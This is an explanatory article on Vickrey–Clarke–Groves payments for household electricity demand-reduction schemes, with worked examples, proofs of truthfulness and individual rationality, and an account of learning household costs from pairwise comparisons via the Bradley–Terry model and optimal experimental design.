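# Truthful reporting with Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments when a planner learns preferences from feedback

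## What is the planner's problem, and what counts as solving it?

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments are a way of paying people to take on shares of a job so that none of them gains by lying about what a share costs. They are named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, whose papers appeared between 1961 and 1973. The result is standard in mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested people with private information. It assumes that everyone can state their costs in full. In recent work, the planner instead infers costs from simpler answers, such as "I would rather have A than B", and the question is how far the guarantee that no one gains by lying still holds.

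The running example is electricity. On a cold, still evening a grid may run short of power, and paying households to use less can be cheaper than paying a power station to produce more. Britain's grid operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), has bought such cuts since November 2022 through its Demand Flexibility Service. By March 2026 more than 2.46 million homes and businesses had signed up, according to NESO (2026). Over 99% of the meters registered in the winter of 2024/25 belonged to customers who made their cuts by hand, according to NESO's *Demand Flexibility Service (DFS) Winter Review* (2025). That can mean leaving the oven off or running the washing at midnight, which some households hardly notice and others mind a great deal. A meter can record roughly how much electricity a household gave up, but not how much the household minded.

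### Costs, allocations and money

Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, set the problem up as follows. A planner (the grid operator) deals with $N$ agents (the households). An allocation $a = (a_1, \ldots, a_N)$ lists what each agent supplies, in this case kilowatt-hours of reduced use. The feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the allocations that get the job done: if the grid needs a cut of $P$ kilowatt-hours, these are the allocations whose parts add up to $P$. Each agent has a private cost $c_i(a) \ge 0$, which the planner cannot observe. The planner wants the feasible allocation with the lowest social cost,

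$$J(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i(a).$$

For example, two households might have to cut 3 kWh between them. Household A's cost is 10p times the square of the kilowatt-hours it gives up, and household B's is 20p times the square, so each further cut costs a household more than the last. An equal split costs A 22.5p and B 45p, or 67.5p in total. The best allocation has A cut 2 kWh and B cut 1 kWh, which costs 40p plus 20p, or 60p in total. A planner who knew both rates could calculate this allocation, but each household knows only its own rate and the planner knows neither.

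An agent's utility is the payment it receives minus its cost, $u_i = p_i - c_i$, both measured in money. The formula assumes what economists call transferable utility; *The VCG Mechanism*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (Singh and de Raaij, 2026), calls it quasi-linear utility. A household must be able to put a price on a chilly evening, and that price must not depend on how much money the household has already received. The planner also treats a pound as worth the same to everyone.

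That last part matters more for the planner's goal than for anybody's incentives. Someone who values each pound twice as much still ranks outcomes by payment minus cost, so the same payments will move them in the same direction. But the planner also adds up people's costs in pounds. If a poor household would accept £1 for a cold evening that a rich one would not accept for less than £5, the planner minimises social cost by giving the cold evening to the poor household, and counts the difference as a saving. Honest reporting doesn't fix this, because the problem is in what the planner has chosen to minimise.

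### Why paying people what they ask fails

The obvious procedure is to ask each agent for a bid $b_i$, which states a cost for every allocation. The planner then picks the feasible allocation with the lowest total bid and pays each agent the amount it bid. Economists call this pay-as-bid, or a first-price auction, and it is used in practice. NESO's *Demand Flexibility Service Post Consultation Update and Preparing for Go Live* (2026) lists the British service's payment structure as "Pay as bid, utilisation only", where "utilisation only" means that nobody earns anything for standing by.

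Under this rule an honest agent makes no profit, since its payment equals its cost. Household A receives 40p for cuts that cost it 40p. If A instead claims a rate of 40p, four times the true one, while B stays honest, the planner shifts work from A to B, and A cuts 1 kWh while B cuts 2 kWh. A still receives 40p, but its cost drops to 10p, so it is 30p better off. The true social cost rises from 60p to 90p, and the planner's bill doubles from 60p to £1.20.

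A would have done worse by exaggerating more, because it would have lost too much of the work. If both households bid in this form, A always does best by claiming a rate 20p above whatever B claims, while B does best by claiming 40p above A. Because there are only two suppliers and the planner must have the cut, each household has reason to keep raising its claim in response to the other, without limit. More bidders or a price ceiling would stop the rise, but neither would make honest bidding the most profitable choice.

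The British service provides rough evidence of how bids behave. In the first seven tests of the winter of 2023/24, the operator guaranteed to accept any bid up to £3,000 per megawatt-hour. The payments in NESO's *Demand Flexibility Service Winter 2023* (2024) work out at £3,000 per megawatt-hour delivered in each of those tests, so bidders seem to have asked for almost exactly the maximum. In February the operator withdrew the guarantee and made bidders compete for a limited amount. The average accepted price fell to £1,893 in the first competitive test and £568 by 1 March. For the following winter, NESO put the average accepted bid at £210.

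The nuisance of switching off an oven probably did not fall by nine-tenths in a year, but the drop is a poor measure of how far anyone had overstated their costs. The operator was also buying less, 50 megawatts on 1 March against 200 in the first competitive test, so it could accept only the cheapest offers. The bidders were energy suppliers and other intermediaries, with expenses and margins of their own, and NESO itself warns that it created the competition artificially and that the data are limited. The £3,000 bids are better evidence of overstatement, because bidders asked for that figure when it was sure to win.

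### The three aims

In this literature, a mechanism consists of one rule that turns bids into an allocation and another that turns bids into payments. Landolt and colleagues require it to have three properties. Let $\bar{b}_i = c_i$ be agent $i$'s honest bid, $b_{-i}$ the other agents' bids, honest or not, and $a^*(b)$ the mechanism's allocation. Let $U_i(b_i \mid b_{-i})$ be the utility agent $i$ gets, evaluated at its true cost, when it bids $b_i$ and the others bid $b_{-i}$.

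The first aim is truthfulness. For every agent, every alternative bid $b_i$ and every set of bids $b_{-i}$ from the others,

$$U_i(\bar{b}_i \mid b_{-i}) \ge U_i(b_i \mid b_{-i}).$$

The second is individual rationality, which means that an honest agent never loses by taking part, so $U_i(\bar{b}_i \mid b_{-i}) \ge 0$ whatever the others bid. Singh and de Raaij compare the agent's utility with what it would have had if it had not taken part, instead of with zero. The two versions agree if an agent that stays out has zero utility. That is a reasonable assumption for a household that declines to turn its heating down, but less so if the household would experience a blackout as a result.

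The third property, efficiency, requires the chosen allocation $a^*(\bar{b})$ to have the lowest social cost in $\mathcal{F}$ when everyone bids honestly. Pay-as-bid satisfies this, and it also satisfies individual rationality because an honest bidder breaks even. But it is not truthful, so bidders have reason to bid dishonestly, and the efficiency guarantee is then of no practical use because it covers only honest bids.

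Truthfulness alone is just as easy to achieve. The planner could ignore all bids, have A and B cut 1.5 kWh each, and pay each of them a pound. Neither could gain by lying and both would be better off, but the social cost would be 67.5p when 60p was possible. Meeting all three aims at once is harder. VCG payments do this by paying each agent, in effect, the amount its participation saves the others. The three aims don't limit how much the planner pays in total.

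### How strong a kind of honesty?

This standard is demanding because honesty must be a household's best choice whatever the others bid. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, and many authors call such a mechanism strategyproof. Since a household can decide what to report without guessing what its neighbours will say, the planner doesn't have to guess what households believe about one another.

A weaker standard asks only that truth-telling be an equilibrium, so that no agent gains by lying if all the others are honest. Suppose the operator paid a bonus to each household whose answers matched those of similar homes on the same street. Honest answers would earn the bonus if the neighbours were honest, but if the neighbours all pretended to hate a cold bedroom, a household would earn it by pretending too, so lying can also be an equilibrium. A Bayesian version requires only that honesty be best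 on average over the costs the others might have, again assuming that they report them honestly.

Even when honesty is a dominant strategy, some lies may leave the liar no worse off, because dominance requires only that honesty be at least as good as lying. Dominance also covers only one agent changing its report at a time, so neighbours may still gain by agreeing to lie.

A planner that works from estimated costs usually cannot guarantee exact truthfulness, so it aims for approximate truthfulness instead. This means that, whatever the other agents do, no agent can gain more than a stated amount $\epsilon$ by misreporting. The strength of this guarantee depends on the stakes. An $\epsilon$ of 5p would be negligible to a factory, but it is an eighth of household A's entire cost for the evening.

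### Comparisons in place of cost reports

So far, we have assumed that every household can fill in the form. But a bid is a function that gives a price for each pattern of cuts the planner might choose, and few people could say what even one hour without heating is worth to them. Researchers often infer such costs from people's choices. In *Survey evidence on cost-effective residential flexibility contracts for electric vehicles*, Rigaux, Hamels and Ovaere (2025) ran a survey and choice experiment with around 3,000 households on contracts with different comfort limits and payments. Households' answers implied a cost of about €2 for each degree of lost indoor temperature. For electric cars, the implied cost of lost range was almost nothing while more than 100 km remained, and €0.40 per kilometre below that. Respondents would probably not have described that threshold if asked to state their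 costs directly.

Liepold and Madlener (2025), in *What Will You Accept?*, used the same kind of method to find out what compensation 10,346 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland would want for letting someone else control their heat pumps or car chargers. People asked for less if they kept some control, which is another preference that few would think to write on a form.

In preference-based learning, the planner asks an agent which of two allocations it would rather have, records the answer, and repeats with other pairs. It then fits a cost function to the answers, commonly with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people pick the better option more reliably when the difference between the two is bigger. Landolt and colleagues trace the approach to research on bandit problems, where a learner must choose repeatedly among options of unknown value. Its best-known use today is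 in fine-tuning language models. Earlier work on VCG payments also used feedback, but agents had to report a number for the allocation they had just experienced. Landolt and colleagues think that even this is unrealistic for household electricity.

An easier question may measure a slightly different quantity, however. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines experiments that measure people's preference between two lotteries both by asking them to choose one and by asking them to value each. The share of people who seem to prefer the safer lottery can differ between the two methods. Random error in the answers could produce some difference by itself. But if part of the difference is real, a planner who replaces cost reports with comparisons will minimise a slightly different social cost.

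The combination of assumptions is also odd. The household cannot say what a cut costs it, yet the planner must guard against it distorting its answers for profit. Landolt and colleagues put no limit on dishonest answers. An agent may draw them from any distribution and change its strategy over time.

Most of the oddness disappears once we see how little a household must know to lie profitably. Household A can do it without knowing that its rate is 10p, as long as it knows that it gains by appearing to have higher costs and says slightly too often that it prefers the smaller cut. In a simulation by Landolt and colleagues, true cost parameters lay between 0.1 and 0.5 dollars per squared kilowatt-hour, and one household answered 1,000 queries as if its own parameters were 0.2 higher. When the planner paid agents their estimated costs, this raised the household's utility by up to 0.22, while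 understating the parameters by 0.2 lowered it by at least 0.40. A guarantee that holds against every possible strategy also covers crude ones like this. In the British service, the bids come from companies, and NESO saw several of them continually adjusting their prices to market conditions.

The honest household is the harder case because all three aims assume it already knows its true preference. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) studies people who must make an effort to work out what they want, which weakens the usual link between what they choose and what they would prefer on reflection. It finds that better-designed mechanisms can restore this link in some applications but not in others. A household that ticks the first box without thinking is saving itself effort, without meaning to take anyone's 30p. The definition of truthfulness compares honest reports with dishonest ones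 but ignores the effort of preparing an honest report, so a mechanism can fully meet the definition even when that household would be better off guessing.

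## How do VCG payments make honesty the best choice?

Pay-as-bid fails because an agent's own bid sets its price. Under VCG payments, the planner chooses the allocation the same way but calculates each agent's payment from the other agents' bids.

The simplest case is a job that one person does alone. Suppose three plumbers could repair a boiler at costs of £100, £130 and £150. The customer hires the lowest bidder and pays the second-lowest bid, so if all three are honest, the cheapest plumber gets £130. If that plumber bids £120 instead of £100, nothing changes. If the plumber bids above £130, they lose a job that would have made them a £30 profit. The second plumber could win by bidding £90, but would then lose £30 by receiving £100 for work that costs £130.

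### Vickrey, Clarke and Groves

*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed this second-price rule for contracts and sales. It also gives a rule for divisible goods, such as electricity. Vickrey imagined a public agency that buys a commodity from a few suppliers, each of whom reports how much they would sell at every price. The agency works out how much each should supply, then prices a supplier's units one at a time. For the tenth unit, for example, it pays the market price that would have resulted if that supplier had stopped at ten units and everyone else had behaved competitively. A supplier's report therefore affects how many units it sells, but not the price of any given unit. Vickrey doubted that anyone could fully justify the scheme, because it pays suppliers more than the competitive price.

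*Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) deals with goods that everyone shares, such as street lighting. If people pay in proportion to the value they report, they have reason to understate it and let their neighbours pay. Clarke split each person's bill into two charges. The fixed charge depends on how much of the good society would provide if the planner replaced that person's report with a preset share of the cost. For each extra unit provided because of their report, the person also pays a variable charge equal to the cost of supplying it minus what the others say it is worth to them. Since nobody can alter their own fixed charge, people do best by asking for an extra unit exactly when it is worth more to them than its net cost to everyone else. The pivot term in the modern formula comes from Clarke's idea of working out what would happen without a person's report.

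Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, extended the idea to any organisation whose head must coordinate divisions that are better informed than the head. Each manager keeps the division's own profit and also receives the profit that the head, based on the managers' messages, expects the rest of the organisation to make, minus a constant. A manager paid this way wants the whole organisation to do well, and the head does not need to check whether the messages are true. Groves allowed managers to pass on only part of what they know, and proved that honesty is an equilibrium. According to Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, Groves and Loeb proved a stronger result in 1975: honesty is a dominant strategy when agents can report their preferences in full. Clarke had already proved this for preferences that a single number can describe.

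Soviet researchers were studying similar problems at the time. In *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, Novikov (2026) dates their work on rules for self-interested subordinates to 1969 and notes that researchers in the two traditions did not cite each other in the early years.

### The formula and the proof

Let $\mathcal{F}_{-i}$ be the set of feasible allocations in which agent $i$ supplies nothing. Given the bids $b$, the planner chooses

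$$a^*(b) \in \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} b_j(a)$$

and pays agent $i$

$$p_i(b) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{F}_{-i}} \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(a) \; - \; \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(a^*(b)).$$

*Exploring Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism for Electricity Markets* (2016) points out that VCG uses the same allocation rule as pay-as-bid, so the two mechanisms differ only in their payments. The first term in the payment formula, the pivot term, is the lowest cost at which the other agents say they could do the whole job. The planner subtracts the costs they report for their shares of the chosen allocation. The difference is how much agent $i$'s participation saves them.

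To see why honesty is best, write $H_i(b_{-i})$ for the pivot term. Agent $i$'s utility is its payment minus its true cost:

$$U_i(b_i \mid b_{-i}) = p_i(b) - c_i(a^*(b)).$$

Substituting the payment formula gives

$$U_i(b_i \mid b_{-i}) = H_i(b_{-i}) - \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(a^*(b)) - c_i(a^*(b)),$$

and grouping the last two terms gives

$$U_i(b_i \mid b_{-i}) = H_i(b_{-i}) - \Big[ c_i(a^*(b)) + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(a^*(b)) \Big].$$

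Agent $i$ cannot influence $H_i$, which contains only the others' bids. The bracket is the social cost of the chosen allocation, with agent $i$'s cost at its true value and everyone else's as reported. Agent $i$ therefore wants the planner to pick the allocation that makes the bracket as small as possible. If it reports $c_i$ honestly, the sum that the planner minimises is exactly this bracket. For any other report $b_i$,

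$$c_i(a^*(c_i, b_{-i})) + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(a^*(c_i, b_{-i})) \;\le\; c_i(a^*(b_i, b_{-i})) + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(a^*(b_i, b_{-i})).$$

Subtracting each side from $H_i(b_{-i})$ reverses the inequality, so $U_i(c_i \mid b_{-i}) \ge U_i(b_i \mid b_{-i})$, which is the definition of truthfulness. The outcome is also efficient, because when everyone is honest the planner minimises the true social cost.

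Honesty is agent $i$'s best choice even if the others lie, as long as their bids don't react to agent $i$'s bid. Clarke noticed that a person may profit from lying if someone else adjusts their report in response. Sealed bids prevent this if nobody leaks them.

### Three households

Suppose a third household, C, joins A and B, and the grid now needs a cut of 20 kWh. Cutting $a$ kWh costs A $0.1a^2$ pounds, as before, and costs B and C $0.2a^2$ pounds each. In the best allocation, cutting one more kilowatt-hour must cost every household the same, or the planner could save money by shifting some of the cut from one household to another. So $0.2a_A = 0.4a_B = 0.4a_C$, and A cuts 10 kWh while B and C cut 5 kWh each. This costs A £10, B £5 and C £5, or £20 in total.

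To find A's payment, the planner works out what would happen without A. B and C would each cut 10 kWh at a cost of £20, so the pivot term is £40. In the chosen allocation, their costs total £10. A receives the difference, £30, and has a utility of £20.

Without B, household A would cut 13.33 kWh and C would cut 6.67 kWh, at a total cost of £26.67. In the chosen allocation, A and C have a combined cost of £15, so B is paid the difference of £11.67. After B's own cost of £5, its utility is £6.67. C has the same payment and utility as B.

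Now suppose A claims a rate of 0.2, twice the true one, and the others stay honest.

| | A is honest | A claims 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts by A, B and C (kWh) | 10, 5, 5 | 6.67 each |
| True social cost | £20.00 | £22.22 |
| A's true cost | £10.00 | £4.44 |
| VCG payment to A | £30.00 | £22.22 |
| A's utility under VCG | £20.00 | £17.78 |
| A's utility under pay-as-bid | £0.00 | £4.44 |

The lie earns A £4.44 more than honesty under pay-as-bid but £2.22 less under VCG. The £2.22 loss equals the amount by which the lie raises the social cost, as the formula for $U_i$ implies. Understating has the same effect under VCG. If A claims 0.05, it has to cut 13.33 kWh, receives £35.56 and bears a cost of £17.78, which again leaves it with £17.78.

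Vickrey's unit-by-unit prices show this another way. If A cuts $x$ kilowatt-hours, B and C share the remaining $20 - x$ at a cost of $0.1(20-x)^2$, so A's payment is $40 - 0.1(20-x)^2$. A therefore receives $0.2(20-x)$ per kilowatt-hour for cutting a little more, which starts at £4 and falls to £2 when A has cut 10 kWh. A's own cost of cutting a little more is $0.2x$ per kilowatt-hour, which reaches £2 at the same point. At these prices A would choose to cut 10 kWh, and an honest report leads the planner to choose that amount for A, while a lie makes it stop too early or too late.

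On average A earns £3 per kilowatt-hour, while B and C earn £2.33. Vickrey objected that the scheme favours large suppliers in this way.

Honesty remains A's best choice even if B lies. Suppose B doubles its claimed rate to 0.4. A's utility is then £30.48 if it reports honestly and £27.73 if it claims 0.2. B's lie costs B £1.22 and earns A an extra £10.48, so neighbours who can share their gains have a reason to coordinate their bids.

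### Why the pivot term must leave the agent out

Truthfulness holds for any pivot term that does not depend on agent $i$'s report, but individual rationality, which requires that no agent lose by taking part, depends on which pivot term the planner uses. Suppose the planner set A's pivot term to the lowest cost to B and C over all of $\mathcal{F}$, including allocations in which A does some of the work. That cost is zero, because A could cut all 20 kWh and B and C would do nothing. A's payment would then be minus £10, so A would pay £10 as well as cutting 10 kWh, and end up £20 worse off. B and C would also each end up £20 worse off, so no household would sign up, even though honesty would still be everyone's best report.

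Taking the pivot term over all alternatives is harmless when agents receive goods instead of doing work. Nisan does this in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* and proves individual rationality assuming that no alternative has negative value for anyone. For costs, Nisan says, the planner should instead base the term on what would happen "when i does not participate".

Landolt and colleagues work with costs but take the minimum over the whole of $\mathcal{F}$. Taken literally, their formula can never produce a positive payment, because the chosen allocation is itself in $\mathcal{F}$ and the others' lowest possible cost cannot exceed their cost there. Their assumption that some allocation costs nobody anything does not fix this, because the problem is agent $i$'s cost in the allocation that minimizes the others' cost. They probably intend the minimum over only those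 allocations that exclude agent $i$, since they explain the assumption by saying that agents have no cost when they are not part of an allocation. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) states this restriction explicitly by setting the excluded bidder's quantity to zero.

With the restriction in place, the proof is short. Let $a^{-i}$ be the allocation in $\mathcal{F}_{-i}$ that is cheapest by the others' bids. Agent $i$ does nothing in it, so $c_i(a^{-i}) = 0$. The planner was free to choose this allocation, since it also belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, and therefore

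$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \Big[ c_i(a) + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(a) \Big] \;\le\; c_i(a^{-i}) + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(a^{-i}) \;=\; H_i(b_{-i}).$$

An honest agent's utility is the right-hand side minus the left-hand side, so it cannot be negative.

This proof requires agent $i$ to have no cost when it stands aside. If it does have a cost, perhaps because the neighbours run noisy generators to make up the shortfall, its utility may fall below zero. The version of individual rationality that Singh and de Raaij use still holds, which means that an honest agent is at least as well off as it would have been if the others had done the job without it.

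The other participants must also be able to do the job without the one being paid. In Nisan's example, a planner buys a route through a network where each link has a different owner, and Nisan assumes that there is always a route that avoids any given link. Without one, the pivot term would be undefined and the link's owner could demand any price. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* considers this a mild assumption for electricity, at least when there are many bidders and the operator can buy what it still lacks in a later market. With only three households, the operator would probably want a power station in reserve.

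A dishonest agent has no such protection and can lose money. If B claimed to have almost no cost, it would have to cut nearly all 20 kWh. This would truly cost B nearly £80, but it would be paid only about £26.67. For this reason, *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020) assumes that nobody bids below cost when it discusses individual rationality in electricity markets.

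### Could a different payment rule do the same?

A planner who dislikes these payments might hope to find another rule with the same virtues. Economists say that payments have the Groves form if

$$p_i(b) = h_i(b_{-i}) - \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(a^*(b)),$$

where $h_i$ can be any function of the others' bids. VCG payments are the case in which $h_i$ is the pivot term $H_i$. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that the mechanisms that are both efficient and truthful in dominant strategies are exactly those with Groves payments.

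As Holmström explains, their proof assumed that agents could have any preferences, or at least any continuous ones. A planner can often rule some preferences out. If every household's cost is known to be some rate times the square of its cut, there are fewer possible lies to deter, and a cheaper rule might be enough. Holmström showed that such knowledge usually does not help. His result holds whenever the possible cost functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also possible. Quadratic costs with rates anywhere in a given range satisfy this condition. So do the cost functions that Landolt and colleagues try to learn, which are weighted sums of known features with a limit on the size of the weights.

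The reasoning is easiest to follow when one number describes an agent's cost. Let household A's true rate be $\theta$ and its claimed rate $m$, and hold the other bids fixed. Let $S(m, \theta)$ be the social cost, at A's true rate, of the allocation that the planner picks when A claims $m$. Any payment rule can be written as a Groves payment plus some extra amount $g(m)$, so A's utility is a constant minus $S(m, \theta)$ plus $g(m)$. An efficient planner picks the best allocation when A is honest, so $S$ is lowest at $m = \theta$ and its slope in $m$ is zero there. If honesty is also A's best choice, the slope of A's utility must be zero at the same point, so $g'(\theta) = 0$. This is true for every possible $\theta$, so $g$ is constant and the payment has the Groves form. Holmström's general proof applies the same idea along a smooth path from one cost function to another, without assuming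 that $g$ has a slope.

This argument fails if there are gaps between the possible costs. Suppose the planner knows that A's rate is either 0.1 or 0.2. A would lose £2.22 by claiming 0.2 when its rate is 0.1, so the planner could deduct £2 from A's payment whenever A claims 0.1, and A would still prefer to be honest. The deduction depends on A's own report, so the new rule does not have the Groves form. If every rate between 0.1 and 0.2 were possible, a household with a rate just above 0.1 could avoid any such deduction with a tiny lie.

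Holmström regarded the theorem as bad news, because a planner who wants efficiency and dominant-strategy truthfulness must use Groves payments, which have awkward properties, including that they need not add up to zero. The planner can still adjust $h_i$, but individual rationality limits how far. If A's rate could be arbitrarily high, its share of the work could be arbitrarily close to zero, and its utility would then be close to $h_A - H_A$. To keep A from losing money in that case, $h_A$ must be at least $H_A$, so the VCG pivot term is the lowest that the planner can safely use. A planner who was sure that no rate exceeded 0.5 could take £6.67 off A's pivot term in the three-household example.

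The planner can also give each agent $i$ a weight $w_i$ and minimise the weighted sum of costs. The lecture notes *Mechanisms with Payments* show that truthful reporting is still the best choice as long as agent $i$'s payment counts agent $j$'s cost at $w_j / w_i$ of its reported value. A planner who worries that minimising the total cost in pounds would leave poor homes with the cold evenings could count those households' costs double. The weights must not depend on what the households report, otherwise the households would have a new reason to lie.

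Kevin Roberts's 1979 theorem, given in the same notes, applies when there are at least three possible outcomes and agents may have any preferences over them. In that case, payments can secure truthfulness only if the planner maximizes a weighted sum of this kind, with optional fixed bonuses for particular outcomes. The theorem does not cover households that care only about their own cuts, so other objectives may be possible for them.

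### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that agent $i$'s cost $c_i$ is a fixed function that the agent knows. Suppose instead that the cost of an evening without heating depends on how cold the night will be, and that B has seen a better forecast than A. A might then want to change its bid after seeing B's, because it could learn about its own cost from B's bid. Honestly reporting its current beliefs would therefore no longer be A's best choice for every possible set of bids from the others.

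The proof also needs transferable utility, because it adds costs to payments. Clarke explicitly assumed that demand for the shared good does not change with income. If household A's cost changed with its payment, it would have no single function $c_A$ to report.

The remaining assumption is that the planner finds the minimum social cost. Suppose its software stops early and, given honest reports, has A cut 8 kWh and the others 6 kWh each. The social cost is then £20.80 instead of £20, and A's utility is £19.20. If claiming a slightly lower rate makes the software return the best split, A gains 80p by lying. It can't gain more, because its utility is the pivot term minus the social cost, and no allocation has a social cost below £20. In general, an agent can gain at most the difference between the social cost of the allocation found when it reports honestly and the lowest possible social cost,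 with both calculated by taking the others' bids at face value.

The proof still holds if the planner limits the options in advance, for example to whole kilowatt-hours, as long as it finds the true minimum among them. The shorter list then replaces $\mathcal{F}$. The proof no longer applies if the planner fails to find the best option on the list. A planner that has to infer costs from a few hundred comparisons can miss it even with perfect software, because the costs it minimises are not quite the households' own.

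## What can be learned about costs from comparisons?

Suppose the grid operator asks household A whether it would rather cut 3 kWh or 1 kWh. The larger cut costs A 90p and the smaller one 10p. If A always chose the cheaper option, the operator would learn which cut costs less but not by how much, since a gap of £8 would produce the same answers as a gap of 80p. But people choose less consistently when the costs are close, so how often A picks each option gives the operator some information about the size of the gap.

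### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard description of this inconsistency is the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to rank chess players, and Bradley and Terry used it in 1952 to analyse taste tests of pork, according to *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019). The chance that agent $i$ prefers allocation $a$ to allocation $a'$ is

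$$\Pr(a \succ a') = \sigma\big(u_i(a) - u_i(a')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If both options come with the same payment, the payments cancel and the probability of each choice depends only on the cost difference $c_i(a') - c_i(a)$. An agent picks each option half the time if the costs are equal. It picks the cheaper option 73% of the time if the difference is £1, 88% if it is £2 and 99.3% if it is £5.

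The planner can work backwards from the frequency of a household's answers to estimate the size of a difference in cost as well as its sign. If a household picks the smaller cut in 73 answers out of 100, the odds are 73 to 27. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is almost exactly 1, so the planner estimates a difference of £1.

Landolt and colleagues use "honest" in an unusual sense, for an answer drawn at random with the probability that the model gives. When two options differ by £1, an honest household names the one it likes less 27% of the time. A careful household that always named its true favourite would count as dishonest, and the planner would overestimate how much its costs differ.

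### From answers to a cost function

The planner cannot ask about every pair of allocations, so it needs a way to generalise from the pairs it does ask about. Landolt and colleagues assume that each agent's cost is a weighted sum of $d$ known features:

$$c_i(a) = \langle \theta_i, \phi_i(a) \rangle = \sum_{l=1}^{d} \theta_{i,l}\, \phi_{i,l}(a).$$

The planner chooses the features $\phi_i$ in advance and has to learn the weights $\theta_i$. Economists and statisticians call such a cost linear because it is linear in the weights, even if the features are curved. Household A has one feature, the square of its cut, with a weight of 0.1. In the simulation by Landolt and colleagues, each room of a house has its own feature, the square of the energy given up in that room. The choice of features matters because, if A's discomfort grew with the cube of its cut, a planner using squares would never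 find out, however many questions it asked.

To estimate the weights, the planner uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the answers it received as probable as possible. Suppose it asks A the opening question 100 times and A picks the smaller cut 69 times. If A's rate is $\theta$, the cost difference is $\theta \times (3^2 - 1^2) = 8\theta$, and the probability of any particular sequence of answers with 69 smaller cuts is

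$$\sigma(8\theta)^{69}\,\big(1 - \sigma(8\theta)\big)^{31}.$$

This is largest when $\sigma(8\theta) = 0.69$, which gives $\theta = 0.1$. The same answers would be about 440 times less probable if A's rate were 0.2. With several features and many different questions, the planner maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\Big(\big\langle \theta_i,\; \phi_i(\text{rejected}_k) - \phi_i(\text{chosen}_k) \big\rangle\Big),$$

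where $K$ is the number of questions. Landolt and colleagues print the difference the other way round in their main formula, which would turn costs into benefits, but their appendix has the right sign.

This is ordinary logistic regression on differences between features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best weights without getting stuck at a local optimum. The planner also sets a limit $B$ on the length of the weight vector. Without one, a household that answered every question the same way would get an infinite estimate, because larger weights would always fit its answers a little better.

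The planner estimates each household's weights from that household's answers alone. Pooling answers from similar households would require fewer questions, but A's answers would then affect the estimated costs of B and C, and therefore A's own pivot term. The proof that truthful reporting is in each household's interest under VCG would no longer apply.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons can't determine the overall level of an agent's costs, because adding £5 to the cost of every allocation leaves the differences between them, and so the agent's answers, unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun likewise note that when AI developers estimate scores from people's comparisons of model outputs, the data determine only the differences between scores. Landolt and colleagues therefore assume that some allocation costs the agent nothing, which fixes the level of all its other costs.

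Of its three aims, the planner needs this assumption only for individual rationality. Constants do not affect which allocation is cheapest, and they cancel out in the VCG payment. But if taking part costs a household £5 whatever it is asked to cut, perhaps because someone has to wait at home for an engineer, no comparison between cuts will reveal that £5, and the payment may not cover it.

Comparisons can also fail to separate features that always move together. If every option cuts the heating in the living room and the bedroom by equal amounts, the planner can learn the combined cost of the two cuts but not the cost of each. Landolt and colleagues rule this out by requiring the available feature differences to span all $d$ dimensions.

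The scale of costs is harder to learn from comparisons. A household whose costs are twice as high as A's, but whose answers follow them only half as closely, would choose each option as often as A does. The planner needs to know the scale because it adds up costs across households and pays the households in pounds. Landolt and colleagues assume that the planner knows the rationality parameter, which measures how closely answers follow utility, and set it to 1.

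Attaching money to the options would let the planner measure differences in cost in pence. Suppose A is equally likely to choose a 3 kWh cut with an extra 80p or a 1 kWh cut without it. The larger cut must then cost A 80p more than the smaller one, however inconsistent A is on other questions.

### Choosing the questions

Some questions are more informative than others. Suppose a two-room household loses $\theta_1$ if the living room goes unheated for an evening and $\theta_2$ if the bedroom does. The planner could ask about one room at a time, comparing a home where only that room is cold with a fully heated home. Or it could use half its questions to compare having both rooms cold with having both heated, which estimates $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, and the other half to compare a cold living room with a cold bedroom, which estimates $\theta_1 - \theta_2$. If all answers are equally noisy, the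 second plan needs half as many questions for the same precision, because every answer carries information about both rooms.

To find such plans in general, write $x = \phi_i(a) - \phi_i(a')$ for the feature difference in a question. A design $\pi$ gives the share of the questions that the planner devotes to each $x$, and its design matrix is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, x x^\top.$$

The quantity $x^\top V(\pi)^{-1} x$ measures how uncertain the planner remains about the cost difference in question $x$. Ideally, the planner would minimise the largest of these values, which is called G-optimal design. D-optimal design, which is easier to compute, instead maximises the determinant of $V(\pi)$ and so minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights.

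Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two goals lead to the same designs, and that the largest uncertainty under such a design is exactly $d$. No design can make it lower, because the average of $x^\top V(\pi)^{-1} x$ over the questions in the design always equals $d$. In the two-room example, asking about the rooms separately gives a largest uncertainty of 4. The better plan gives 2, which equals $d$, so no plan can do better.

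The planner never needs more than $d(d+1)/2$ different questions for an optimal design, roughly because a symmetric $d \times d$ matrix has that many separate entries. The limit is 3 questions for two rooms and 55 for ten. The planner asks each question many times.

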